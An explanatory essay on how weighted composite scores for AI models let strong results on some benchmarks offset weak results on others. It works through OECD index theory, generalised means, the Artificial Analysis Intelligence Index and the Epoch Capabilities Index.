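# When gains on one task may offset failures on another in composite AI capability scores

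## How a weighted sum lets one score offset another

A composite AI capability score is a single number that summarises how well an AI system does on several tests. The tests are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, with a rule for marking the answers. A formula combines the benchmark scores into one figure. Companies, researchers and journalists use such figures to rank systems, to follow progress from year to year, and sometimes to decide whether a system is fit for a job.

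Governments and international bodies combined statistics on income, schooling, health or pollution to rank countries long before the method was applied to AI, and most of the theory comes from that work. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that a composite is easier to read than a battery of separate indicators and can track progress over time, but may also "disguise serious failings in some dimensions". This can happen because, when the formula is an average, a high score on one test makes up for a low score on another. The formula fixes the rate at which one offsets the other, even if its builder never considered that rate.

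### From a table of results to one number

Two imaginary systems, X and Y, take three tests (coding, mathematics and translation), each scored out of 100. X scores 70 on all three. Y scores 100 in coding, 100 in mathematics and 10 in translation. Each test result is a component, and a system's separate component scores form its profile. The simplest composite is the plain average, which is 70 for both systems.

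A weight is the number by which the formula multiplies a component before adding it to the others. Weights usually sum to 1, so a plain average of three tests gives each a weight of one third. The OECD points out that equal weighting is still a form of weighting. Weighting tests equally can also weight skills unequally. If four of six tests are coding tests, coding gets two thirds of the total weight.

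Real tests rarely share a unit. One reports a percentage, another a number of minutes, and a third a count of errors. Before adding the scores up, the builder has to normalise them, which means converting them to a common scale, usually 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. The common "min-max" method subtracts the lowest score from each score and divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest, so the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), a benchmark that a research community assembled from many tasks, applies min-max across the models on each task in one of its two summaries. A model's normalised score therefore depends on which other models are included, and adding one very weak model may raise all the other models' scores.

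### The exchange rate

Write s₁, s₂, … sₙ for a system's component scores and w₁, w₂, … wₙ for the weights. The weighted sum is

C = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose the score on component i rises by one point, the score on component j falls by d points, and nothing else changes. The composite changes by wᵢ − wⱼd, which is zero when d = wᵢ/wⱼ. A one-point gain on i therefore offsets a loss of wᵢ/wⱼ points on j. This ratio is the exchange rate between the two components, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution.

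With equal weights, a one-point gain on one test offsets a one-point loss on another. Y scores 30 points higher than X in coding and 30 points higher in mathematics, which exactly offsets its 60-point deficit in translation. If the builder had given coding a weight of 0.5 and the other two tests 0.25 each, one point of coding would offset two points of translation, and Y would beat X by 77.5 to 70.

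The rate at which one score offsets another depends only on the weights. A one-point drop in translation therefore lowers the composite score by the same amount whether translation falls from 95 to 94 or from 11 to 10, though a user may consider the first drop trivial and the second another step towards uselessness. The only limit on offsetting is the maximum score for each task. Under equal weights, a system with no translation ability can still score as high as 66.7 by earning full marks in coding and mathematics.

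Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derived the same result from a more general starting point. They asked how much a country would have to gain on one variable to offset the loss of one unit on another, whatever the composite's formula. The answer is approximately the composite's slope with respect to the variable that falls, divided by its slope with respect to the variable that rises. In a weighted sum, each slope is the variable's weight, so the ratio is constant and applies to large changes as well as small ones. Choosing weights therefore means choosing rates of exchange between variables. Anyone who adds up weighted scores has accepted compensability, the possibility of offsetting a disadvantage on some variables with a large enough advantage on another. Munda and Nardo observe that, in a hypothetical sustainability index, economic growth could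 then substitute for any amount of environmental destruction, and clean air could make up for a loss of drinking water.

Most builders of indices intend weights to reflect importance, and an earlier OECD document recommended setting them that way. Munda and Nardo call the practice inconsistent. A variable's importance doesn't depend on its unit, but its weight in a sum has to change whenever the builder changes the unit or range of the scale. Nor can any set of weights express the view that translation matters more than anything else and that no amount of coding skill can replace it, since a larger weight on translation only increases the coding gain needed to offset a given loss in translation.

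Munda and Nardo accept only one procedure for setting the weights in a weighted sum. The evaluator adjusts two options until they look equally good, and each such judgement gives an equation in the weights. For n components, n − 1 judgements and the condition that the weights sum to 1 determine all the weights. Conversely, choosing weights commits the evaluator to treating certain options as equally good. An evaluator who gives the three tests equal weights is committed to treating X and Y as equally good. Different weights would separate these two systems, but some other uneven profile would then tie with X. For example, with weights of 0.6 on translation and 0.2 on each of the other tests, a system that scores 100 in translation and 25 in both coding and mathematics also reaches 70.

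The algebra is beyond dispute, but the advice Munda and Nardo attach to it is more debatable. They consider non-compensatory rules compulsory wherever weights are meant to represent importance. The OECD handbook, for which Munda supplied the material on aggregation, repeats the point about trade-offs but is less strict. Its test is whether the builder states an objective openly and checks the chosen formula against it.

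Offsetting also happens within each component, because a test score is itself an average, often over hundreds of questions. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives a minimal example in which the score on one question rises by 0.20, the score on another falls by 0.20, and the mean does not change. He also analyses data from Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median net change in the score was 0.0068 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than one percentage point. The average change per question, ignoring direction, had a median of 0.0678, or nearly seven percentage points. Reynolds does not count the pairings as 32 independent findings, because they share questions and related models, but they do show that a component score can barely change while much of the change on individual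 questions cancels out.

### Rules that allow less offsetting

A builder who wants less offsetting can keep the weights and change the kind of average. The usual tool is the generalised mean, a family of averages with one adjustable exponent, p:

Mₚ = (w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ + … + wₙsₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The weights again sum to 1. The formula raises every score to the power p, takes the weighted average, then raises the result to the power 1/p. At p = 1 this gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for three equally weighted scores is the cube root of their product. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. As p falls without limit, it approaches the system's lowest score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies this family of means to AI scores and calls p the "compensability exponent", because a lower p lets strengths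 make up less for weaknesses.

The exchange rate now depends on where the system stands. For small changes, one point on component i offsets

(wᵢ/wⱼ) × (sⱼ/sᵢ)^(1−p)

points on component j. At p = 1 the second factor equals 1 and the constant rate returns. For Y, whose coding score is ten times its translation score, a point of translation is worth 10 points of coding under the geometric mean and 100 under the harmonic mean. A whole point is a large step for a system that has only 10, so the trades that Y could actually make are less extreme. If it raised translation from 10 to 11, its geometric mean would survive a fall of about 9 points in coding, and its harmonic mean a fall of about 48.

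The last column of the table gives the translation score Y would need, with full marks in the other two tests, to match X.

| Rule | X (70, 70, 70) | Y (100, 100, 10) | Translation score Y would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 70 | 46.4 | 34.3 |
| Harmonic mean | 70 | 25 | 43.8 |
| Minimum | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| At least 50 on each test | passes | fails | 50 |

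In *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods for a possible index of national wellbeing. They note that the geometric mean still lets a proportional gain on one component cancel a proportional loss on another. With equal weights, a system can halve its translation score, double its coding score and keep the same composite score. Offsetting a loss of a given number of points is still possible when a score is already low, but it takes a larger gain elsewhere.

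The geometric mean is also zero whenever any one score is zero, and min-max normalisation gives a zero to the lowest-scoring system on each test. Fourati avoids a zero mean by raising any score below one millionth of a point to that value. The choice of floor can change the result greatly. A system with scores of 100, 100 and 0 gets a geometric mean of about 0.2 with a floor of one millionth of a point, and 21.5 with a floor of one point.

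The choice of mean matters more when a model's scores are uneven; for X, every mean gives 70. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that handle both images and text, uses the harmonic mean to give the most weight to each model's weakest results. Some of its 42 models moved by up to ten places between the arithmetic and harmonic rankings. The overall order hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.94 or above between the harmonic ranking and the arithmetic, geometric and minimum rankings. But a high correlation is little help to someone about to pick one of the models that moved ten places. In the worked example of da Silva Vieira and colleagues, however, the choice of method changed the ranking of countries significantly.

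The minimum allows no offsetting, but it changes only when the weakest component's score changes, which Fourati considers too infrequent to be practical. A system that improved from 70, 70, 70 to 100, 100, 70 would still score 70.

A conjunctive rule replaces the single score with a minimum for every component, such as 50 on each test, which X meets and Y does not. The minimums can differ, so the builder can require 90 in one subject and 30 in another. With a minimum of 50 on each test, a system scoring 50, 50 and 50 passes, while one scoring 100, 100 and 49 fails despite an average of 83, even though the missing point may be only measurement error. A builder can also combine thresholds with a weighted sum. For example, da Silva Vieira and colleagues mention veto thresholds, which restrict the sum to ranking only the candidates that clear them.

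The word "non-compensatory" has a loose sense and a formal one. In *The Ordinal Input for Cardinal Output Approach of Non-compensatory Composite Indicators*, Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2019) begin with the loose sense, in which a unit cannot offset a loss on one indicator with a gain on another. Under the formal definition, which Fishburn and Plott proposed independently in the 1970s, a comparison between two candidates may depend only on which criteria favour which candidate, not on the size of the differences. Y is ahead of X on two tests out of three, so a majority count puts Y first and treats the 60-point gap in translation as a single defeat. The remedy that Munda and Nardo recommend is non-compensatory in this formal sense. It lets weights mean importance again, but it does not protect against a disastrous score on one test.

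### Scale, trade-off and reach

Whether this offsetting is a fault depends on what the score is for. Reynolds, of Humber Polytechnic and the University of Toronto, distinguishes three questions that readers of a single score easily confuse.

Components are commensurable if a difference of a given size means the same thing on each. Normalisation does not guarantee this, since a rise of 0.05 on a legal test and the same rise on a quantitative test may represent quite different amounts of improvement, even if both scales run from 0 to 1. Equal weights do not guarantee it either, because components that vary more between systems have more influence on the ranking. If every system scores between 88 and 90 in coding and anywhere from 20 to 90 in translation, translation will largely determine the order. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026), which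 benchmarks how well language models draw diagrams of business processes, reports finding no evidence that any metric deserved more weight than another, so it averages them equally and describes the totals as "descriptive summary indices".

Compensability is the question of whether a gain on one component may offset a failure on another for a given interpretation or use. A weighted sum allows this offset across the whole range of reported scores. Reynolds holds that this may be acceptable for a descriptive index, a composite that only summarises results on a stated set of tests. He considers it unacceptable where the target has a bottleneck or a red line.

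A bottleneck is a component whose weakness limits the whole result, however strong the others are. If the job is to translate foreign reports and then analyse the figures in them, Y's perfect mathematics is of little use because the figures are garbled in translation. A red line is an outcome that no gain elsewhere is allowed to offset. In Reynolds's example, a law firm will not accept a finished memo with a citation that nobody can find. Whether something is a bottleneck depends on how the work gets done, so evidence can refute the claim that it is one. A red line is a decision, which Reynolds describes as a choice about which errors may trade off against other gains. Testing can show how often a system crosses a firm's red line, but not whether the firm drew it in the right place.

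Projectibility, the last of the three, is whether the composite supports claims about anything beyond the tests and conditions that produced it. An average of 70 on coding, mathematics and translation is not, by itself, evidence about legal research or next year's version of the same system. As an example of scores that don't carry over, Reynolds cites Jung and colleagues, who gave language models questionnaires designed to measure sexism, racism and moral attitudes in people. The models' rankings on the questionnaires did not match their rankings by behaviour on related tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. This problem is separate from the other two, because a carefully weighted index may predict nothing outside its own tests and a crude sum may still predict one narrow outcome rather well.

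Even a composite score used only for description loses information when it is published without the results on each benchmark. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a platform for testing how AI models affect the people who use them, the models with the best totals were not the best on every benchmark, and switching to equal weights changed parts of the ranking. One model, Terra, led another, Luna, by so little on the positive measures that leaving out either of two benchmarks reversed their order. The paper concludes that evaluators should publish totals together with the results on each benchmark. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* reports averages for each kind of ability but no overall total, arguing that its tasks are too varied for one to be meaningful.

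Reynolds's position on compensability is a conceptual argument, illustrated with invented results for the law firm. It also depends heavily on the word "descriptive". A builder may intend a total only as a summary of test results, while a buyer reads it as advice on which system to choose, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases. The distinction between summary and advice is useful only if it can separate acceptable from unacceptable offsetting in scores that people publish and rules that they might adopt. Eight cases, from public indices of AI models to developers' danger thresholds, can be used to test whether it does.

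## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as a descriptive average

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, comes close to a pure descriptive index. It is a weighted sum, and the company publishes the tests, the weights and the component scores. A November 2026 report in the trade publication PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, describes the index as "the independent scorecard" that both Anthropic and Google cite.

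Artificial Analysis revises the index often. It released version 5.0 in October 2026 and version 5.0.1 in November. The November update changed only the grading of one test. Both versions contain nine evaluations in four categories, and each category makes up 25% of the total. One evaluation, AA-Omniscience, contributes two components, so the sum has ten terms. The last column of the table shows each weight divided by the number of tasks, which is how much the index rises when a model fully solves one more task.

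| Category | Component | What the model has to do | Weight | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from multi-week business projects | 15% | varies |
| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows across simulated business software | 5% | 0.008 |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long professional documents | 5% | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to real open-source software | 15% | 0.11 |
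| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 technical tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 research workflows in a terminal | 15% | 0.21 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 physics problems | 10% | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 3,000 factual questions | 10% | 0.003 |
| General | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination rate | The same 3,000 questions | 5% | varies |
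| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions refined from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test | 10% | 0.01 |

### What one point offsets

Since the index is a weighted sum, the exchange rate between two tasks is the ratio of their weights. A one-point gain on FrontierCode offsets a loss of three points on AutomationBench-AA or GDP.pdf, one and a half on HLE-Diamond, or one on Terminal-Bench-Science. For example, a model that drops from 9% to 6% on GDP.pdf can make up the loss by gaining one point on FrontierCode.

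The rates are steeper when counted in tasks. Solving one more CritPt problem, in all five attempts the company allows, adds as much as answering 25 more HLE-Diamond questions or completing about 33 more business workflows. These rates depend on the sizes of the test sets as well as the weights, and few readers of the total will have calculated them.

The two AA-Omniscience components come from the same answers. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate reflects how often it gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it did not know, and the index uses 1 minus that rate. Accuracy has a weight of 10% and the hallucination component 5%, so one point of accuracy offsets a two-point rise in the hallucination rate. If a new model's hallucination rate is 40 points lower than its predecessor's, the index gains 2 points, enough to cancel a 20-point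 loss in accuracy. That trade might suit someone who uses a model to look up drug interactions better than someone who checks every answer anyway.

AA-Briefcase needs a conversion first, because its result is an Elo rating and not a percentage. Elo ratings, which chess players use, are estimated from head-to-head comparisons. Here AI judges compare two models' work on the same task for the quality of its analysis and presentation, and a third part of the rating reflects how many fixed requirements each model met. Artificial Analysis converts the combined rating with the formula

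component = (Elo − 500) / 2000

and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The scale is anchored to one model, GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, with a rating of 1000, so that model enters the sum with 0.25, or 25 points out of 100. One point on this 100-point scale takes 20 Elo points. Because AA-Briefcase has one and a half times the weight of HLE-Diamond, 13.3 Elo points are enough to offset one point on HLE-Diamond.

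The cut-off removes this exchange for ratings below 500 or above 2,500, where further changes don't affect the index. The company also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index. Elo ratings can drift as new models arrive, so two models with the same published rating today may have different frozen ratings and contribute different amounts to their totals. The company reserves the right to change the constants as models improve. If it narrowed the range from 2,000 Elo points to 1,000, each point inside the range would count twice as much, though the published weight would still be 15%.

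### Equal totals from different profiles

Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of language-model designs shows the four category scores beside the total where the data allow. The snapshot of 2 November 2026 (Raschka, 2026) lists Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, with a total of 26.0 and category scores of 40.6 in Knowledge Work, 18.9 in Coding, 13.0 in Science and 31.7 in General. The plain average of these scores is 26.05. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total but twice the Science score. Raschka warns against using his category scores to reconstruct official totals, because he uses current Elo ratings and Artificial Analysis uses frozen ones, but in this case the average matches the official total to within rounding.

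Strengths on different tasks also offset each other near the top of the ranking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5.0, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives GPT-6 Astra 57. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model on FrontierCode, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, while Astra had the best on Terminal-Bench-Science, with 63%, and on the CritPt subset. A software team and a physics group could reasonably choose different models, and the one-point gap in total score would not help either group decide.

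No model led on all nine evaluations. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, but its index total was only 46. On HLE-Diamond it scored 37% against 68% for Opus 5.5, which lowers its total by 3.1 points relative to Opus. A buyer who chose a model for terminal work by totals alone would have passed over the leader on the most relevant test. By late November Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65, but a buyer would still need to look at its scores on the individual evaluations before using that total to choose a model.

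The index also excludes cost, which Artificial Analysis reports alongside the score, so readers must decide how to weigh the two. Under version 4.3, in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53, and the company noted in its announcement that they had different strengths. Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while Astra did better on AutomationBench-AA and on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (59.1% to 52.0%). The index's tasks cost an average of $7.63 each to run with Fable 5.1 and $3.26 with Astra.

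### New versions change the rates

A comparison table from Google DeepMind lists Astra at 57 and Fable 5.1 at 49 on version 5.0. If the figure for Fable 5.1 comes from the same settings as its earlier 53, the change of version turned a tie into an eight-point gap. A shift in Astra's favor is consistent with the changes Artificial Analysis made, which removed SciCode, where Fable 5.1 had been ahead, and added Terminal-Bench-Science, where Astra leads, at a weight of 15%. Because the weights and tests changed together, how much each contributed to the gap cannot be determined from the two totals alone.

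The category weights have changed three times in 2026. Before version 5.0, the Knowledge Work category was called Agents and some tests were in other categories, so this table compares category weights, not identical sets of tests.

| Version | Knowledge Work (earlier Agents) | Coding | Science | General | General points offset by one Coding point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January 2026 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
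| 4.1, June 2026 | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% | 1.33 |
| 4.2 and 4.3, September 2026 | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| 5.0, October 2026 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |

Between June and September, the value of a Coding point, measured in General points, fell by half. In October it regained half of that loss. The company's stated reasons for its revisions included harder, more realistic tasks and more weight on private tests, but users' needs are unlikely to have shifted back and forth that quickly. One point on Terminal-Bench 4.0 still offsets two on AutomationBench-AA, as it did in version 4.3. Other rates changed even between tests that stayed in the index. One point on Terminal-Bench 4.0 used to offset one point on GDP.pdf and now offsets two, because the weight of GDP.pdf fell from 10% to 5%.

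Applying the 30/20/20/30 weights of version 4.3 to Mistral Large 4's four category scores raises its total from 26.0 to 28.1, and the weights of version 4.1 give 27.2. The model never received either score, since the older versions used other tests, but the calculation shows that changing the weights alone can shift a total by two points. Under version 4.3, two points separated the first-placed models from the third.

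A larger shift affected open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to IT之家, the best of them trailed the leader by 3 points under version 4.3 and by 12 under version 5. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot had not yet released; the best models already available for download scored 32 points and trailed by 26. The site attributes the wider gap to the removal of public tests that developers had optimised for. The new version also put more weight on long, practical tasks, and either change could have widened the gap.

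Comparisons over time therefore need scores from a single version, and those are scarce. Raschka found overall version 5.0 scores for only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that had a page at Artificial Analysis. He stores the older scores in separate fields. Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index alongside version 5 to place models from different years on a common scale.

### Why a weight is not a share of influence

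When a component has a weight of 15%, each point scored on it adds 0.15 points to the index. Its influence on the ranking of models also depends on how much their scores on it vary and how closely those scores correlate with scores on the other components, so that influence need not be 15%.

A component's contribution to differences in the composite depends on how widely models' scores on it vary, as well as on its weight. For example, a composite might have two uncorrelated components, one with a weight of 0.15 on which models typically differ from the average by 4 points, and one with a weight of 0.10 on which they differ by 20. The first adds (0.15 × 4)² = 0.36 to the composite's variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and the second adds (0.10 × 20)² = 4. The first component therefore accounts for about 8% of the composite's variance, despite its larger weight.

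Published results contain a mild case of this. On FrontierCode, the four models for which IT之家 gives figures scored between 25.2% and 28%. FrontierCode has a weight of 15%, so the gap between the best and worst of them contributes 0.42 points to the difference in their index scores. HLE-Diamond has a smaller weight but separates Opus 5.5 from Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3.1 points. FrontierCode hardly matters among these four models, but it has more influence over the full ranking because the stronger models do better on it.

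Test builders can change a component's influence without changing its weight. When every good model scores near the maximum on a test, the test adds about the same amount to each total and stops affecting their order. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from version 4.2 because models had saturated it. The new edition of CritPt has 70 problems, but the index uses only 40 of them, because Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. Suppose one model solves 50 of the 70 problems and another solves 60, and both solve the easy 30. Their scores are 71% and 86% on the full set, and 50% and 75% on the hard subset. Since CritPt has a weight of 10% in either case, the same ten-problem difference is worth 1.4 points of the index with the full set and 2.5 points with the hard subset.

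The effect of correlation is harder to see. When two tests are highly correlated, a composite that includes both in effect counts one ability twice. Suppose three tests have equal weights and equal spread, and the first two correlate at 0.9 with each other and not at all with the third. A model's result on either of the first two then accounts for about 75% of the composite's variance, and its result on the third accounts for 21%. These shares overlap, so they do not sum to 100%.

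Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?*, propose this kind of share as the proper measure of a component's importance. Their statistic, the correlation ratio, is the fraction of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if the component were held at a fixed value. They applied it to six composites, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that stated weights often differed widely from measured importance. Adjusting the weights does not always fix this, because when components are strongly correlated, there may be no set of positive weights that gives each one the importance the composite's builder intended.

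*BenchScope* (2026) measures how many independent signals a set of AI benchmark scores contains. It uses the participation ratio, which equals the number of tests when their results are unrelated and falls to 1 when they all move together. For six tests of equal spread in which every pair correlates at 0.7, the ratio is 1.7. The paper found that the six scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, carried roughly two signals' worth of information. Even with this much overlap, the average can hide a weaker result on one test. The model with the best composite score ranked 441st of 4,576 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. That is within the top tenth, but a buyer looking for a mathematics model would have wanted one of the 440 ahead of it.

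The figure of two signals may not apply to the Intelligence Index, which uses different tests and a smaller, stronger group of models. Tests with similar names also don't necessarily count the same ability twice. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science come from overlapping teams, run in the same software and together make up 25% of the index, but they measure different things at least for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 67% on one and 34% on the other. Determining how many separate signals the index contains would require computing the correlations among all ten components, and doing so again for each new generation of models.

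None of this alters the exchange rates, which describe what would happen if a model's results changed. One point on FrontierCode offsets three on AutomationBench-AA even if every model in the ranking has the same FrontierCode score. Readers who see "15%" tend to take it as a measure of influence, meaning how much a benchmark accounts for the way existing models rank.

### The case for the index, and what changes when developers aim at it

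The case for an index of this kind depends largely on what its maker discloses. Readers who think one point in coding should not offset three points in document work can reweight the component scores and get another ranking. Artificial Analysis states that the suite is primarily in English and text-based, that it tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately, and that the index "may not apply directly to every use case". Since December 2026 it has also had a separate safety index, so a model's tendency to comply with harmful requests does not enter the Intelligence Index, where good coding could offset it. Raschka uses the total as "a broad check on a model release", a purpose for which offsetting does little harm, and adds that one cannot tell from a difference in score which design choice caused it.

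Artificial Analysis presents its index as more than a descriptive average. It calls the index a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence" and is confident that no other metric is more useful for comparing models. The first claim needs evidence that the tests represent abilities beyond the tasks they contain, and the second depends on who is choosing a model and for what purpose. The published weights provide neither that evidence nor that context. The index's arithmetic is defensible as a summary of nine evaluations, but its name encourages people to read it as a measure of overall intelligence.

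Strict scoring within some evaluations does not stop gains elsewhere from offsetting failures in the index. AutomationBench-AA, for instance, scores a workflow zero if the model breaks a required rule, regardless of what else the model did in that workflow. But the index then averages that zero with the scores from 656 other workflows, multiplies the average by 5%, and adds the result to a sum in which slightly more success on FrontierCode can make up for the loss.

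So far the models' scores have been treated as fixed facts to summarise. But developers who know the formula and want a high total can choose where to improve. Haupt and colleagues (2026) analyse this with a principal-agent model from economics, in which one party, the principal, rewards another, the agent, according to an imperfect measure of what the principal wants. Here the users of AI models are the principal, the developer is the agent, and the benchmark score is the measure.

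A textbook version of such a model is enough to show what the weights do. Suppose a developer can raise its score on component i by eᵢ points at a cost of ½cᵢeᵢ², so that each further point costs more than the last, and suppose that a point on the index brings it a benefit of b in sales and reputation. It chooses the improvements that maximise

b(w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ) − ½(c₁e₁² + … + cₙeₙ²)

The best choice is eᵢ = b·wᵢ/cᵢ, so a component's improvement is proportional to its weight and inversely proportional to how hard it is to improve. If FrontierCode and AutomationBench-AA are equally hard to improve, the developer gains three points on the first for every point on the second. This serves users only if they also value a FrontierCode point three times as much. Abilities outside the index, such as competence in Swahili, have a weight of zero and get no effort in this simple model. In practice,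 training often carries over from one ability to another, which makes this neglect less harmful, but it is more harmful where abilities compete for the same training time.

Developers can also raise a score in ways that are worth nothing to users, for example by training on leaked answers. Suppose the cost of these empty gains has the same form as the cost of real improvement, with a constant k in place of c. The developer then uses both methods, and the empty share of its gain is c/(c + k). Three quarters of the rise in the score is empty if k is a third of c, and one quarter is empty if k is three times c. This share doesn't depend on the benefit b, so a more famous index produces more real and more empty improvement in the same proportion, unless its maker changes k.

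Artificial Analysis says it added private tests "to prevent gaming". Evaluations with private questions or answers rose from 40% of the index's weight in version 4.2 to 45% in version 4.3 and, according to IT之家, 60% in version 5. Frequent revisions also discourage gaming, because preparing for a test loses its value once the test is removed, but they make scores from different months hard to compare. Keeping tests private makes answers harder to memorise, but it does little to stop a developer from training on thousands of tasks of the same type, which may or may not help users with their own work.

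Secrecy also doesn't change the exchange rates between tasks, which developers can exploit with honest improvements. A company might be choosing between two finished versions of a model, the second of which is 4 points better on FrontierCode and 10 points worse on GDP.pdf. The gain adds 0.6 points to the index and the loss subtracts 0.5, so a company that wants the higher total releases the second version, and customers who bought the model to read contracts get the version that is worse at reading them.

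## The Epoch Capabilities Index and majority rankings, which set no weights by hand

Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, so anyone who dislikes them can pick others. Some researchers try to avoid picking weights at all. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a statistical model to estimate how informative each benchmark is about a system's ability. Others count each test as one vote and rank systems by majority. In Epoch's index, a gain on one benchmark can still offset a failure on another, at a rate that differs between systems. A majority ranking does not take the size of the failure into account.

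### One ability for each model

Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can still compare them because it links benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles item response theory, a set of statistical techniques for comparing students who sat different exams. Each AI model has one ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score p on the benchmark is

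p = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model should score 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 95% if it is three units above. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because models go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a small range of ability.

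Ho and colleagues estimated the difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They searched for the values that minimise the squared gaps between actual and expected scores, with a small penalty on large values. Since the formula contains only differences between C and D, the scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

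According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the public index now uses a Bayesian fit instead of plain least squares. This fit produces a range of plausible values for each ability. The exchange rates derived below apply to the 2025 paper's method.

### The exchange rate depends on the model

Suppose that the difficulties and slopes stay fixed while a least-squares fit finds one model's ability from its scores s₁, s₂, … sₙ. At the best-fitting value of C, the gaps between actual and expected scores balance out:

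α₁p₁(1 − p₁)(s₁ − p₁) + … + αₙpₙ(1 − pₙ)(sₙ − pₙ) = 0

(The penalty adds a term that depends only on C, so it does not affect the rates.) Each gap counts in proportion to αp(1 − p), which is the steepness of the curve at the model's position. If some scores change and the ability stays the same, the changes must cancel when multiplied by these factors. One point on benchmark i therefore offsets

αᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / αⱼpⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

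points on benchmark j. Where the model fits well, the actual score s is close to p and can stand in for it. This is a derivation under the stated assumptions, and Epoch does not publish such rates. For benchmarks with equal slopes it gives the following figures.

| Expected score on the other benchmark | p(1 − p) | Points there offset by one point on a benchmark at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
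| 70% or 30% | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.0099 | 25 |

A drop from 95% to 90% on one benchmark doubles a model's errors there, but a gain of less than one point on a benchmark where it scores 50% offsets the drop. If two benchmarks have equal slopes, even a drop from 95% to 45% on the easier one leaves the fitted ability unchanged if the score on the other rises from 50% to 59.5%.

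These rates have a statistical cause. Epoch AI explains that when scores are near 0% or 100%, models with a wide range of abilities get almost the same score, so the benchmark is poor at telling them apart. That is a good reason to give the benchmark little weight when estimating ability, but not a reason for a hospital or a bank to care less about failures on easy tasks, which may well be the tasks it needs done.

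The rates of exchange between benchmarks also change from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, an index value of 142. The model scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition math problems, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. If the slopes were equal, one point on OTIS Mock AIME would offset about 1.1 points on FrontierMath. For a stronger model that scored 95% and 50%, it would offset only 0.2 points. Epoch AI describes harder benchmarks as more informative about general capability. This is true for models that can do a fair share of the tasks, but for a weak model that solves 1% of FrontierMath, an easier test is more informative.

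If several benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, the fit reproduces the average score. The two imaginary systems from the start, X with 70 on every test and Y with 100, 100 and 10, would then tie here too.

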